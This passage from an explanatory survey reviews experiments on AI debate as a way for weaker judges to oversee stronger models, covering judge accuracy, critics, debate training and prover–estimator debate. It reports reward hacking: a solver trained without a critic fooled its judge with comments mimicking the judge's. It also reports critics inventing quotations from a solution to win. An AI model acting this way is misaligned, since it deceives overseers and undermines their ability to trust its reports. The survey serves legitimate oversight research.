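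| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the middle two judges. They think Gemma is probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 is no weaker than the debaters. On the image questions, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference.

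Even when debate helped, every judge did better by reading the article itself. The debaters had passed on only part of what it contained.

The study also examined cases where the debater or adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right for 88 percent of the questions with an article and 84 percent of the text questions without one. A judge who believed every adviser would be right on 84 percent of the text questions without an article, but would never catch a mistake. The actual judges came close to this, because advisers convinced them about equally often whether right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judges caught far more of the wrong answers and rejected slightly more of the right ones.

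### Debaters with knowledge but no proof

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debaters who know more than the judge but have no hidden text to quote. They wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each judge chose an answer, read a debate and chose again.

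Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant improvement, while consultancy made no significant difference. But 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The percentages match 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 judges, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9 percent of the time. In another experiment, judges read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over, but the rise from 50.6 to 58.4 percent was not statistically significant. A weighted vote combining several people's answers worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

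Results with language models as judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although the fall could be due to chance.

Economists would call most of what these debaters say cheap talk. A judge who knows nothing about supersonic aircraft can compare the two accounts for consistency, but can't check either against a source.

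### Critics who can check an answer

A mathematics problem or a computer program gives the judge something to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's solution, then decided whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its solution alone. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why.

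The scores in the table below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The percentages are the shares of problems each model solved on its own.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
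| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. The first gain depends partly on the prompt, since it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

A debater's bigger lead over its judge in solving problems didn't guarantee that debate would help. Debate helped with the largest Qwen model, which solved about 9 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, but made no difference with the middle-sized one, which led its judge by 13 points.

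Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairings that didn't benefit. Their judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated its objections as testimony. In the other three pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points.

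Five pairings are too few to rule out other explanations. *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), a post that the same researchers rewrote in June, reports that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability. The judges in the two failed pairings are small models, so their limited ability could also explain the failures.

Removing the rebuttals didn't measurably change the results, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) likewise found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. These experiments mostly show the value of a second opinion, and they don't test recursive debate, which relies on its later rounds.

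### Training debaters to win

The theory is about debaters that have learned to win, but the debaters in the experiments above followed instructions and had no special training in debate. In early work by Anthropic (2023), training debaters didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success with language models, again using stories hidden from the judge.

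Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters on mathematics problems with no hidden text. One copy of a model solved the problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. This judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The researchers compared debate training with training the solver without a critic and with training it directly on the correct answers.

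The model trained with debate solved 74.7 percent of new problems at its best, compared with 72.6 percent for the model trained without a critic and 77.3 percent for the one trained with the correct answers. The two-point advantage over training without a critic is small and comes from only seven training runs, four with debate and three without. The difference grew as training went on. The solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding comments made to look like the judge's, and its accuracy fell, while the solver trained with a critic stayed accurate.

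In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They also tried a weakened judge that couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. Against this judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, even though the judge could see the solution. The quotation checker from the story experiments would have caught these, but not a false claim about algebra.

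A further experiment tested separately whether critics could recognize the right answer and whether they could convince a judge of it. The researchers trained critics using the correct answers as feedback. A critic rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right learned to do so reasonably well, but improved only slowly when the reward was for convincing the judge of the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic to learn from. The critic is like the advocate who has run Miller–Rabin but must convince a judge who will only do long division.

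The rules required the judge to decide whether the final answer was right, which is harder than checking one line of a transcript because a solution with a mistake can still end in the right answer. A judge who accepted the critic's objection might therefore still have to solve the problem.

### More attempts and longer thinking

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment describes a way to vary the debaters' effort without training them. For each of 28 problems, the researchers had a model write 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. They could then calculate what would happen if a debater made several attempts and used the one the judge rated highest. This took about 52,500 requests to the model per problem and cost roughly $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

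On programming problems without a critic, more attempts made the chosen solution less accurate, because the judge rated some wrong solutions highly. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the critic choose the best of ten criticisms gave no clear further benefit, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest one.

The researchers also checked whether debate helped only because the models produced more text. They removed the critic and let the solver think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming problems and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on formal mathematical proofs.

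To save money, the debaters worked without private reasoning. The critic would often announce a flaw, realise that it wasn't one, and try again before finding a real mistake. By then the judge had little reason to believe the critic. A debater who has to search for a flaw needs time to reason privately before presenting it.

### A small test of prover–estimator debate

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) appears to report the only published test of prover–estimator debate. The test used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and the same kind of questions about long stories. The estimator could read the story, and a larger language model stood in for the human judge.

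They trained the estimator on the larger model's verdict on each subclaim. This gave the estimator more help than the protocol does, because in the protocol a person judges only the last claim. Even so, the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near one half. The prover's average reward stayed around or below zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

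Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the protocol. They blame a mismatch between its incentives and the way models learn, and say the failure isn't just a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish that, because a model that can't write relevant subclaims would probably fail under any version of recursive debate. They also didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test whether the protocol achieves its main purpose.

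### From quoting a story to solving a problem

The hidden-story experiments are weak evidence that debate will work when the debaters have to derive the answer. Their debaters have nearly everything an informed sender has in economists' models. They can read the whole text, which contains the answer, and quote it as evidence. If a rival quotes selectively, they can quote the missing context. These experiments support the economists' results on rivals with opposed interests, but they don't test whether the honest side can find a flaw when finding it takes a lot of computation.

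Debate's weaker results without a hidden text may reflect the judge's own skill rather than a failure of debate. A judge who hasn't read the story can do little better than guess, but a judge who sees a mathematics problem can try to solve it. If both judges are right 80 percent of the time after a debate, the one who started at 50 percent gains 30 points, and the one who could already score 80 percent alone gains nothing. The judge's skill can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the programming experiments debate helped a judge that solved 65 percent of the problems but not one that solved 52 percent.

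The judges' training may also matter. Kenton and colleagues suspected in 2024 that developers train models mainly to answer questions, which would put debate at a disadvantage against direct answering.

The debaters' mistakes probably explain less. In the 2024 study, they would have chosen the wrong answer to 12 percent of the questions with an article and 16 percent of the text questions without one. Even if every additional mistake misled the judge, the difference would be only four points. But a model can pick the right answer from two options without being able to defend it, so these error rates may understate the honest side's difficulty.

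Researchers could separate some of these explanations by asking the same questions with and without a text. The 2024 study did this with a set of very hard science questions, where the hidden article explains the answer. However, that article gives debaters both the answer and the evidence for it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

Factoring would allow a more precise comparison. Two debaters could argue about whether a number has a factor below some bound, before a judge who can do one division. Researchers could give the honest side the factor in half the debates and make it find the factor within a fixed number of steps in the rest. Longer numbers would make the search harder. None of the experiments above varies the honest side's starting knowledge in this way.
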